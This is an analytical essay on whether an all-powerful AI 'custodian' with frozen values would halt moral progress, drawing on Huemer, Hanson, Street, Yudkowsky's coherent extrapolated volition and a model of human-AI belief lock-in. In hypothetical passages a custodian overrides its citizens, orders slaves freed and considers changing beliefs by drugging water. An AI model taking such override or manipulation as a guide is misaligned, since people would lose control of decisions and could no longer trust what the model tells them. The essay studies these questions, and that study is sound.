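Small families do not conflict with liberalism as Huemer defines it, so that example does little to weaken his argument. Factory farming is a more serious problem for it. Huemer could reply that people have not come to care less about animals, and that factory farms spread because technology made meat cheap and people became rich enough to buy more of it. This is plausible, but it would mean that concern for animals grew more slowly than the power to harm them. Total wrongdoing can therefore increase even while moral beliefs become more accurate.

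In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that values around the world seem to have shifted in a liberal direction, but argues against Huemer that anti-realists can explain the shift better than realists can.

### What surveys show

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. According to Forethought, it shows that as societies industrialise and then turn to knowledge-based work, they tend to become less traditional and more secular, and to care less about survival and more about self-expression. This seems to support Huemer, because it suggests that values in different countries are changing in the same direction.

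In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the same survey to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike, and found that they are moving apart. They compared answers to 40 questions asked from 1981 to 2022, given by 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. For each question, they measured the spread of the countries' average answers. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that values will lock in, summarises their work in *World Value Drift*.

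| Question | Growth in the spread between countries |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is it important for children to be obedient? | 42% |

The spread between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on what researchers call emancipative values, which put the individual's freedom above obedience to the group, and the main gap was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. For example, in each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

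Countries can move apart even while they all become more liberal. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. In Asia and Africa as a whole, however, support for emancipative values hardly changed.

Europe shows a similar division. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) reports, from surveys conducted between 1990 and 2014, that a cultural divide has grown along with the continent's new geopolitical divide since the fall of communism. The cultural divide is clearest in emancipative values.

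These results count against Huemer's claim that liberalisation affects virtually every country, at least in recent decades. They are weaker evidence against his longer history of liberalisation. Forty years is short compared with the centuries it covers, and the questions with the widest new gaps concern sex, family and death, not slavery or torture. The divergence has also slowed. Forethought notes that any such result depends on which values researchers measure and how they weight them.

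The divergence also makes it harder to say which current values are best. The values of rich Western countries have become more unusual by world standards. Engineers who built a custodian in one of those countries and froze its values would probably lock in views about family and sexuality that much of the world rejects, while engineers elsewhere might lock in the opposite views.

### Hanson's case that values are drifting

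Hanson has a much darker explanation for recent moral change. *Our Big Oops* treats culture as evolving by natural selection, much as species do. People copy one another's behaviour, groups end up with different norms, and groups whose norms serve them badly shrink or disappear. This process keeps a culture healthy only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes in the culture itself. Hanson compares this to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed and the bends ahead.

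Three hundred years ago, he says, cultural evolution worked well. The population doubled only about once in a thousand years, so conditions changed slowly. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one became worse at surviving, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours replace it. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years and one elite culture dominates the world. Because people are rich, healthy and at peace, cultures hardly ever die. Our greatest heroes are activists who push for big cultural changes that have little to do with what helps a culture survive.

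Hanson does not think this problem affects technology or business, where one firm can try a new method and others can copy it if it works. Norms are harder to test, because a person who breaks one alone faces disapproval, and the norm's effects may appear only when a whole community grows or shrinks. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people have to infer abstract norms from how others behave. Each person infers something slightly different, so people copy a culture's norms less accurately as those norms become more abstract.

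He considers low fertility the clearest sign of trouble. He also suspects that drift has contributed to mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) would then take over within a few centuries, because they double every twenty years, a rate that would multiply a group about 33,000 times in 300 years.

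Hanson therefore sees the survey evidence of divergence as mildly good news, because selection needs variety. But he thinks there is still far too little variety, and he expects ordinary people outside the West to follow their elites, whose values are probably closer to Western ones.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that makes a culture less likely to survive and spread, even if people had good reasons for it, which is not quite what value drift means in the argument about custody. Abolition illustrates the difference. Slavery lasted for thousands of years among cultures that faced constant war and famine, so strong selection did not remove it. The British abolitionists also resemble Hanson's activists, since they campaigned for a great change and their country lost money and lives as a result. If values were good only when they helped a culture compete, abolition might count as a mistake.

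Hanson's reply to people who do not care about adaptiveness is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something should first want them to exist. This is a good reason to worry about survival, but not to think that whatever survives is right.

Hanson's doubts about how activists win are a bigger problem for premise 3. Activists compete for support, but he sees no reason why the winners should be those whose ideas are good for the whole culture. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, he also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much. If he is right, a society could constantly revise its values without correcting any errors.

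The history of abolition gives him some support, since most Britons accepted the argument against slavery long before religious fear and political rivalry made them act on it. But experience can also test moral claims without any culture dying out, as it did when slaves who escaped refuted their owners' claims that the slaves were content.

A benevolent custodian would strengthen the conditions that worry Hanson by making people still richer and ending war altogether. If he is right, people's norms would drift further under custody while the custodian's values stayed the same.

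### Evolution and the tools of reflection

A deeper doubt is whether human beings can recognise moral truths at all. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw mortal danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. People in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

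Street thinks that moral realists have no good way to explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed human values around as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda, and those values could match moral truth only by luck. Realists can instead say that recognising moral truths helped early humans survive. Street replies that biology has a simpler and clearer explanation. People who felt they should return favours benefited from cooperation, which would have helped them survive whether or not the feeling matched any moral truth.

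A realist may object that people can use reasoning to correct evolution's influence on their values. Street answers that people can only test a value against other values they hold. If evolution distorted most of the values they started with, they are testing distorted values against other distorted values, and no amount of reasoning will remove the distortion.

Huemer thinks evolution explains illiberal values much better than liberal ones. It might well make people favour their own group and seize other people's land, but it would hardly lead them to believe that everyone is equal. Attitudes have also changed too fast for genes to be responsible. Racism in America did not decline in the 1960s because racists started having fewer children than other people. Huemer compares detecting moral truths to knowing mathematical ones. People know a great deal about numbers even though numbers, like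 moral truths, do not cause anything to happen.

His reply shows that people can move away from what evolution favoured, but not that they are moving towards the truth, because even an argument for equality may begin from evolved feelings. If someone concludes that a stranger's pain matters because her own child's pain does, Street's doubts would apply to her starting point. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism differently. He takes one normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false. On his view, evolution adds nothing to the difficulties realists already had in explaining moral knowledge.

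### What freezing would cost on each view of morality

For a moral realist, abolitionists discovered that slavery was wrong much as geologists discovered that the Earth was billions of years old. An AI custodian that enforced the ancient Greek moral code, which accepted slavery, would be enforcing a falsehood. Realism therefore makes locking in a moral error especially serious, but the case for leaving values open to change then depends on whether people can discover moral truths.

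A realist who doubts this ability can still accept the argument. Suppose that an open society has a 50% chance of correcting a grave error if Huemer is right about human moral judgement, and a 5% chance if most of our values are as contaminated as Street's dilemma implies. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Huemer is right should put the overall chance at 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. That is low, but it may be enough to support the argument if the error would otherwise last for a million years. The greater problem is that people with poor moral judgement would also be likely to replace good values with bad ones. Forethought adds that if the true morality is very different from what people want, they may learn it and not care, or prefer not to learn it.

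Anti-realists can also speak of moral discovery, in a different sense. On one view Street describes, people have a reason to do something if they would still think so in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by testing all their values against one another and against the facts. People can then be wrong about what they have reason to do, because they may not have worked out what their values imply. In the 1780s most Britons believed in a universal right to liberty but put up with slavery. Those who saw the conflict and turned against slavery learned something about their own values, even if there are no moral truths beyond human attitudes.

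If there is no independent moral truth, evolution cannot have led people away from it, so its influence on their values does not undermine moral discovery through reflection. Those values are what reflection has to work with. An anti-realist who values reflection can therefore be more confident than a sceptical realist that open societies make moral discoveries. She can also argue that freezing values fails by the founders' own standards. If Archimedes had built a machine to make his values permanent, it would have bound the world to the opinions he held at the time, even if he would have rejected some of them after thinking for longer.

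This version of the argument is weaker where people's basic values differ. Huemer quotes Aristotle's remark that the art of justly acquiring slaves is a kind of hunting or war. Suppose a Greek slaveholder had considered every argument and fact and still held this view without contradiction. He would have made no mistake by his own standards, so abolition would not have been a discovery for him, though it might have been for his slaves. Founders may also see no loss in blocking the views of descendants who simply start from different values. And not everyone wants to live by the results of reflection. Forethought suspects that many people would find the person they became after long reflection undesirably alien.

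The argument is weakest for those who think that moral claims only report present attitudes. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. A founder who believed this would lose nothing by freezing his own preferences, since the custodian would go on giving him what he now wants. A simple relativist, who takes a society's prevailing moral code as the only standard, would say that abolition replaced one code with another, though people discovered some facts along the way, such as that slaves were not content. By that standard, Benjamin Lay was mistaken when he denounced slavery to a society that accepted it.

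Even a relativist might eventually object to the custodian. If free debate persuaded nearly everyone in Syracuse that slavery was wrong, then by the relativist's own standard it would be wrong there, and the machine would still enforce it. On this view, freezing the custodian's values is harmless only if the people's values never change either.

Someone can judge the argument without deciding which of these views is correct. Suppose she gives simple relativism a one-in-three chance of being true and thinks freezing would do no harm if it were. She should then reduce her estimate of the expected loss by a third. The remaining two-thirds would still be vast if the other views imply that a permanent error would be a vast loss.

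## Whether the custodian could make the moral discoveries for us

The strongest reply to the worry about custody is that frozen values are dangerous, so the custodian should do its own moral thinking, perhaps much better than people can. If Archimedes had given his machine open-ended values, it might have concluded that nothing justified slavery and ended it in Syracuse, instead of leaving it to human abolitionists two thousand years later.

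Premise 4 is that a custodian with frozen values would not correct its own grave errors. Whether this describes a given custodian depends on whether its makers freeze its rules, its ultimate values, or only the procedure it uses to revise its values.

### Three versions of Archimedes' machine

Suppose Archimedes gives the machine a code of law and has it enforce the text. If the text lets citizens own slaves, the machine can learn everything about slaves' lives and still act the same way. Even a humane rule would stay as narrow as its author left it. Plato, for example, thought that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks. A machine with that rule would have protected Greeks permanently, but nobody could have persuaded it to protect Thracians.

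Fixed rules can also stop serving their purpose as the world changes. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an AI assistant that must get its users' consent before it does anything important. When its makers write the rule, consent means explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of users' daily lives and builds their trust, because trusting users are easier to help. Users start to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obeys the rule, but the rule no longer protects what the makers cared about.

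In the second version, the machine has a fixed goal and may change any rule that serves the goal badly. If it valued the flourishing of Greek citizens, it would study the slaves honestly but free them only if doing so made citizens better off. If it valued relieving suffering wherever it occurs, it would probably end slavery within a few years, whatever the citizens wanted.

The more general a custodian's ultimate values are, the more of its errors will be errors of fact, which it can correct. A founder could therefore raise *c*, the chance that the custodian corrects a grave error by itself, by giving it more general values. But the founder would have to know which general values were right, and a Greek founder would have had little reason to pick the relief of all suffering. Yudkowsky adds that any short list of principles leaves out most of what people care about. He thinks human psychology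 contains hundreds of separate drives, so an AI that understood ten of them perfectly would still override the rest.

A longer list would not remove the difficulty if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. Spizzirri points out that an AI can represent such values separately but has to choose between them whenever it acts. Its choice depends on how it weights them, and no amount of information about the world can show that the weighting is correct. Berlin's view is controversial, but people who reject it also disagree about the weights.

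In the third version, the machine starts with Greek values and replaces them with whatever values a fixed procedure produces. If the procedure is to consult the most respected philosophers of each generation, Aristotle's followers might well have told the machine to keep slavery. Slavery would probably have ended if the machine instead had to predict what everyone in the city, slaves included, would want after learning more and thinking for longer.

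Premise 4 is true of the first two machines wherever the error lies in the fixed rule or the fixed goal. The third machine has open-ended values, so the argument's conclusion does not apply to it. The reply therefore does not refute premise 4, but it may show how people could have custody without losing moral discovery. Spizzirri does not object to giving an AI a specification of values, but thinks the trouble starts when people close the specification to revision. His diagnosis suggests watching whether a procedure for revising values is itself open to revision.

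### Coherent extrapolated volition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises it as specifying a method for working out what we value, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. In *Indirect normativity*, Pablo gives the example of defining an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

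The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky published in 2004. He introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but there is a clear sense in which he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. His proposal is that a powerful AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, in roughly these steps:

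1. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. Predict what they would want if they could also think faster and better.
3. Take account of the kind of person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the killing out of his volition.
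4. Predict how people would develop together, since they argue with and influence one another. Nobody's values grow in a padded cell.
5. Look for wishes that many of these improved people share, and act on those.

The AI also has to judge how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, "muddle" for how much they contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something needs less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions are too chaotic,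 it should shut down safely.

These rules would have favoured the slaves of Syracuse. Their wish to be free was strong and clear, and nobody would have had to explain it to them. They would also have been asking the AI to stop something. Many owners' wishes were muddled, because they dreaded being enslaved themselves.

Yudkowsky intends the procedure to be temporary. He calls it an initial dynamic, meant to find out what people would want to replace it with. That might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all. While writing, he came to think that the rules about weighing agreement could make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first attempt, so he no longer wanted them in the initial version unless they could avoid that effect.

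One of his stated aims is to allow for moral growth. The AI should look ahead for common practices that will one day horrify people as slavery does now, and end them without waiting for people to notice. In his words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He complains that other proposals of the time gave an AI a few great moral principles and no way to recover if the programmers had chosen the wrong ones.

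This design addresses the worry about lost discovery more directly than any other. If the predictions were good enough, *c* could be higher than the chance that any human society would correct the same error. The objections are about whether there is a fact to predict and who decides how to predict it.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Someone has to decide whose wishes the AI extrapolates. If Archimedes had included only citizens, the slaves' objections would have counted only as far as citizens came to share them. Yudkowsky includes every living human being. He defends this by imagining religious terrorists who are building a powerful AI and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to extrapolate from all of humanity. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it.

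This is a good argument for fairness between human factions, but those factions don't include chimpanzees or digital minds. Yudkowsky would let whether chimpanzees should become citizens depend on humanity's improved wishes. People who knew more and thought for longer might well include them. But the most likely victims of present moral errors would once again depend entirely on others to defend their interests.

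The programmers' starting point may also affect where the procedure ends. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard. He can accept this if all of them lead to a good place to live. Someone worried about moral catastrophe has more reason for concern, because a procedure that approves of itself may still be a bad one. If Archimedes had told his machine to revise its values as the oracle at Delphi advised, and the machine had asked the oracle whether to keep consulting it, the priests would surely have said yes.

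The AI would have no neutral way to choose a procedure for improving people's values. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse list some of the choices that anyone improving a person's values would have to make: how to settle conflicts between the person's wishes, how much weight to give intuitions as against simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from their starting values the person may end up. Forethought notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued at length that the result isn't fixed until these choices are made. Making them according to people's present preferences may build in present mistakes, while using people's improved preferences would require the AI to know already how to improve them.

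These choices matter less if most reasonable procedures lead to the same answer, as many probably would on slavery. It is hard to think of a fair way to inform and improve people that would leave most of them content to be slaves, and once the slaves' own views are included, their wishes carry great weight. The choices matter more on questions where none of the people whose views are extrapolated is a victim.

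A person's improved self may also be a stranger to them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Before he could say how to program one, he would need years of education, during which he would reject many of his people's beliefs. The present Fred probably would not recognise the educated Fred or see any reason to obey him. If Fred instead thought for a million years with a mind the size of a city, his advice might make no sense to any human. If he endorsed something, he might have discovered something wonderful or his values might have gone badly wrong, and the original Fred could not tell which.

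As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, since any good future will contain something that horrifies people today. A broad-minded ancient Greek judge might have stopped a future without slaves, where women voted and nobody sacrificed to Zeus. A check strict enough to stop every disaster would also stop some moral discoveries.

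Some moral lessons may also come only from living through something. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they could not have learned in any other way and can also change what they want. Emancipation may have been like this for a whole society, which had to find out what free labour meant by trying it. An AI could simulate such an experience, but a crude simulation might miss the lesson, and a perfect simulation of slavery might contain conscious beings who were really enslaved.

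Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should leave options open and wait when humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made and nobody can predict. Such a custodian would sometimes need its people to go on living, experimenting and arguing, because it could not finish their moral thinking for them.

### Whether careful thinkers would agree

Coherent extrapolated volition gives an AI nothing to act on unless people's improved wishes overlap. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* thought that good reflection would lead almost anyone to the same moral views. They thought that even a global dictator, in the right conditions, would probably work out what makes the future valuable and then bring it about. If they are right, a wise custodian would not need human help to make moral discoveries.

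There is a serious case that the custodian could make moral discoveries for us. Many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. Humans may also be bad at philosophy. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. Advanced AI could correct errors of fact and reasoning. It could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

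An AI that helped people check facts and spot inconsistencies would have undermined much of the historical defence of slavery. It could have quickly disproved the claim that slaves were happier than free workers, and shown that Condorcet was inconsistent in demanding immediate justice for women but gradual justice for slaves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will probably remove most errors of these kinds, but they do not expect people to converge. They argue that present agreement on the value of health, wealth and freedom is misleading because these things are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people have to decide what to use them for, and a hedonist and someone who values satisfied preferences may want very different futures.

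If anti-realism is true, no independent moral truth exists to lead the custodian and humanity to the same views. Even two people who came to believe in maximising pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Some of those experiences would be unlike anything a human has felt. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the chance of agreement to the chance that two people pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

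Some of Forethought's readers replied that reflection would make them want other people to have their own wishes fulfilled, which would bring everyone's goals closer together. In a footnote, Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, because both the readers and those other people will have changed almost beyond recognition by the time they finish reflecting.

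If moral realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but they may not act on them. Philosophers called internalists think that believing an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may prefer not to find out which acts are wrong, much as they dislike lectures on how much they should give to charity. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

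This problem is smaller for a custodian than for a population. Engineers could try to build an AI that aimed to do whatever turned out to be best, and it would have no income or status to protect. The reply is therefore most likely to succeed if moral realism is true. But if the custodian takes its direction from what people would want, their reluctance could influence it too. Forethought notes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Slaveholders who controlled how their own views were extrapolated could rule out any questioning of property.

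#### The random-walk model

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that present agreement would survive much more thinking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they each walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. On this view, people have done so little moral reflection that they have hardly left the starting point.

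A footnote in Forethought models the comparison by treating a moral view as a point on a plane that reflection moves at random. Two people start at the same point and move independently. Each person's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, as it does for a society whose values change at random. The expected distance between the two people grows at the same rate but is √2 times as large, because when movements are independent, the average squared distance between the people is the sum of their average squared distances from the start.

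Suppose that each year of reflection moves a person's view by one unit. After *n* years, two typical views are then √(2*n*) units apart.

The model leaves out two things that could keep people's moral views from drifting apart. Good arguments might move everyone in the same direction, as better facts and logic should. There might also be a moral truth that people move towards, wherever they start. Both are easy to add. In the table, "shared" means nine-tenths of the variance in each step comes from arguments that affect both people alike. "Pull" means each year's reflection also removes 1% of a person's distance from the truth.

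| Years of reflection | Gap if steps are independent | Gap if steps are mostly shared | Gap if steps are independent but there is a pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 45 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 447 | 10 |

Shared arguments reduce the gap to about a third, but it keeps growing. Even a weak pull, if steady, stops the growth. The gap *D* then settles at about 10, where the yearly pull cancels the yearly scatter (*D*² = 0.99² × *D*² + 2).

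Removing factual and logical errors produces lasting agreement only on questions that facts and logic can settle. On other questions, people's views still diverge, but more slowly. People might also keep agreeing because they check new ideas against the values they started with. In the model, this would pull their views towards the starting point and preserve any error that everyone shared at the start.

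The model is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether reflection resembles a random walk. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion is also about a much harder target than correcting a grave wrong. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to produce a future at least half as valuable as the best feasible one. Two thinkers might disagree completely about what to do with distant galaxies and still agree that nobody may own another person, because the question of ownership has very few possible answers, while the galaxies could be used in a vast number of ways.

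For wrongs like slavery, an open-ended custodian could have a high *c* even if reflection leads people to very different views on other matters. Slavery had articulate victims, and its defenders relied on false claims and double standards. The treatment of digital minds may be different. If nobody can establish whether a mind that enjoys serving has been wronged, owners and critics could correct all their factual mistakes and still disagree. The custodian would find no shared wish to act on, and would either leave the practice alone or apply the tie-breaking rule its makers chose.

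MacAskill and Moorhouse are not complete pessimists either. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through arguments like these, including some about trade between people with different values, he puts it at 5–10%.

### If the custodian does the moral thinking

Suppose the Syracusan machine has open-ended values, correctly concludes that slavery is a grave wrong, and orders every owner to free their slaves by morning. The citizens obey. They even believe that slavery is wrong, because the machine has always been right before, but none of them can explain why it is wrong.

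The slaves have gained nearly everything. In Britain, fifty-five years passed between the Quaker pamphlet of 1783 and the end of apprenticeship, and many slaves died in that time. Anyone who thinks the machine should have waited for the citizens to reach the conclusion themselves would have to justify the delay to the people who remained enslaved during it.

#### Believing it because someone said so

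Philosophers discuss a smaller version of this case as moral testimony. Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Most people find something unsatisfactory in Eleanor's relying on a friend for this, though they see nothing odd in trusting a friend about train times.

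Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she can do none of this. Hills argues that a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right, and that Eleanor cannot, because she does not grasp them. She may still take advice, as long as she weighs the reasons herself.

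The philosopher David Enoch defends moral deference. If someone else is more likely than I am to be right about whether an act would wrong people, then insisting on my own judgement exposes those people to a greater risk for the sake of my moral achievement. Deferring can also express moral concern, because a person who cares about not wronging others has a reason to seek out the most reliable judge.

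In the slave case, Enoch is clearly right about what the citizens should do that morning. Their understanding has some value, but not enough to justify keeping others enslaved for another year. Hills's account still explains what the citizens lack the next day. Some might bring in foreign labourers on contracts the labourers could never leave, without seeing any connection to what the machine had forbidden, so they would need a new order for each new case.

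This matters little in practice if the custodian is always there and always right. If it sometimes makes mistakes, people who understand morality are the only independent check on it. Suppose a wise custodian would correct 90% of grave errors, and people who had kept up their own moral thinking and could overrule the custodian would correct 30% of the rest. Together they would leave 7% uncorrected instead of 10%. That difference is small for a minor wrong but very large for one that would otherwise last a million years. Such people might also overrule the custodian when it was right, which would reduce or even reverse the benefit.

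The freed slaves may be missing something too, because their neighbours may not recognise them as equals. Their former owners freed them because they were ordered to. They can't sincerely apologise, because they don't know what they did wrong, and they may go on feeling contempt. The machine can enforce the slaves' freedom overnight, but it can't enforce this recognition, which depends on what the neighbours think.

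#### What the citizens lose

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic account of what the citizens themselves would lose. Mill grants that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without ever using their own judgement. But he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being, and he compares judgement to a muscle that grows only with use. He also thinks that people who never hear a true belief challenged come to hold it as a dead dogma, repeating the words without feeling their force.

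Carlsmith describes a related loss in an essay on why people should care about ethics even if there are no objective moral truths. He imagines a slave owner who sincerely thinks he treats all men equally, and who may even have written that principle into a country's founding document. Through philosophy, this man can see the contradiction and realize that he is not the person he took himself to be. That realization doesn't by itself commit him to freeing anyone, but he can then choose what to become. A citizen of Syracuse who frees his slaves on command improves his conduct without ever having to face the contradiction, so he learns nothing about himself.

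How much it matters if the custodian makes moral discoveries for us depends partly on a person's view of what makes life go well. A hedonist would count this as a loss only if it made somebody less happy. Someone who thinks knowledge and achievement are good in themselves would call it a loss even if nobody missed them. But few people who value moral achievement would want others to suffer so that there was more left to achieve, just as doctors do not wish smallpox had survived so that they could treat it.

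#### Orders that people can come to understand

People can also obey first and understand later. Outside pressure has often changed what people sincerely believe. Forethought cites Germany and Japan, which embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. The machine could free the slaves at once, explain why, and let the citizens argue about it for as long as they liked. Their children might understand the reasons perfectly well.

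The custodian would have to be careful how it changed people's minds, because a mind that can predict every reaction could probably talk most people into anything. To make the citizens pity slaves, it might put a drug in the water or stage Euripides' *The Trojan Women*, a tragedy about women who become slaves when their city falls. Both could work, but the drug could instil any conclusion equally well, while the play works mainly by showing people something true. That difference is an imperfect test of whether a method is acceptable, since a skilful dramatist can also make an audience love a tyrant. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change would not help much, because successful brainwashing also produces approval.

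More subtly, a custodian could prevent good changes merely by serving people well. If it chose each citizen's reading to suit his existing tastes, a slaveholder would seldom come across a book by a slave. People often acquire values they had no wish for by meeting someone unexpected or trying something they expected to dislike. To let its people keep growing, a custodian would have to leave room for such accidents and sometimes give people things they had not asked for.

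Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He warns against trusting a human who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests, though he thinks different precautions apply to an AI. He also expects people to regain control of decisions under his procedure. As they became wiser, their choices would match what they would want on reflection, and they could govern themselves by direct vote.

A custodian that worked this way would step in quickly when a third party was suffering and hold back when people's mistakes would harm only themselves. It would free the slaves of Syracuse immediately but let the citizens who had owned them discover for themselves what was wrong with slavery, although the citizens could no longer be the people who ended it.

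## What present AI systems show about entrenched values

No present AI system has a custodian's final power over human affairs. People can ignore the advice of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers can retrain the models or switch them off. But people already talk to these models about morality, politics and religion, and developers train new models partly on what people write, so values can pass back and forth between people and AI. This exchange could stop values from changing even if no one intends it, whereas a dominant institution might lock them in on purpose.

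### How an echo can pass for evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and language models can lock each other into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how much a caged hen suffers. At every step, each user gathers a little evidence, which is noisy but right on average. The AI combines the users' overall opinions and tells everyone the result. Users then combine the AI's answer with their own evidence.

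Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it reflects what they told the AI earlier. A user who thinks that hens suffer greatly gets an answer that she helped to produce and becomes more confident in her view. She then reports this confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else. Developers make a similar mistake if they treat users' opinions as independent of the model that helped to form them.

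Whether the echo grows or fades depends on how many people there are and how far they and the AI trust each other. Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, so that there are *N* − 1 users. Let *λ*₁ be the AI's trust in each user and *λ*₂ each user's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means treating another opinion as no less reliable than one's own, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of the weight it claims. The group locks in a false belief if

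(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

Suppose each of *N* − 1 users holds one unit of confidence in some opinion. The AI takes on a share *λ*₁ of each user's confidence, for a total of (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁, and each user then takes back a share *λ*₂ of that total. One round trip therefore multiplies the original confidence by (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂. If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and the evidence determines what the group ends up believing. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group's early beliefs will eventually outweigh everything it learns later.

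In Qiu and colleagues' model, 100 users and one AI with trust of 0.1 each way give a product of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and any more trust leads to lock-in. At 0.11 each way, each round trip multiplies the echo by 1.21, so fifty round trips multiply it by about 14,000. Qiu and colleagues ran the model fifteen times at each of several settings. The group's belief approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

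It is mathematically certain that the locked-in belief is wrong, but it may be only slightly wrong. Users' errors in the model are independent, so across a hundred people they would mostly cancel out even early on. The danger is greater if the early evidence is biased in one direction. For example, if everyone had first visited only the farms that welcome visitors, better evidence would arrive too late to change the belief much.

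Large groups may also be safer than the formula implies. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough for lock-in, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal *λ*₂, and the group would lock in a false belief only if users trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves. Some people may well trust an AI that much if they regard it as an expert. Fact-checking can also weaken the loop, as can any ability that an AI gains without learning from people. Qiu and colleagues leave open which influences would prevail.

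A custodian with open-ended values could be caught in the same loop. Suppose it advised its people for centuries, regularly asked them what they valued, and revised its own values to match. It might find wide and growing agreement and mistake this for moral progress, when its own earlier advice had partly produced the agreement. Its values would stop changing even though its makers had designed them to change. A procedure that worked out what people would want on reflection would avoid this only if it could separate their judgement from the custodian's influence.

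### Simulated users and real ones

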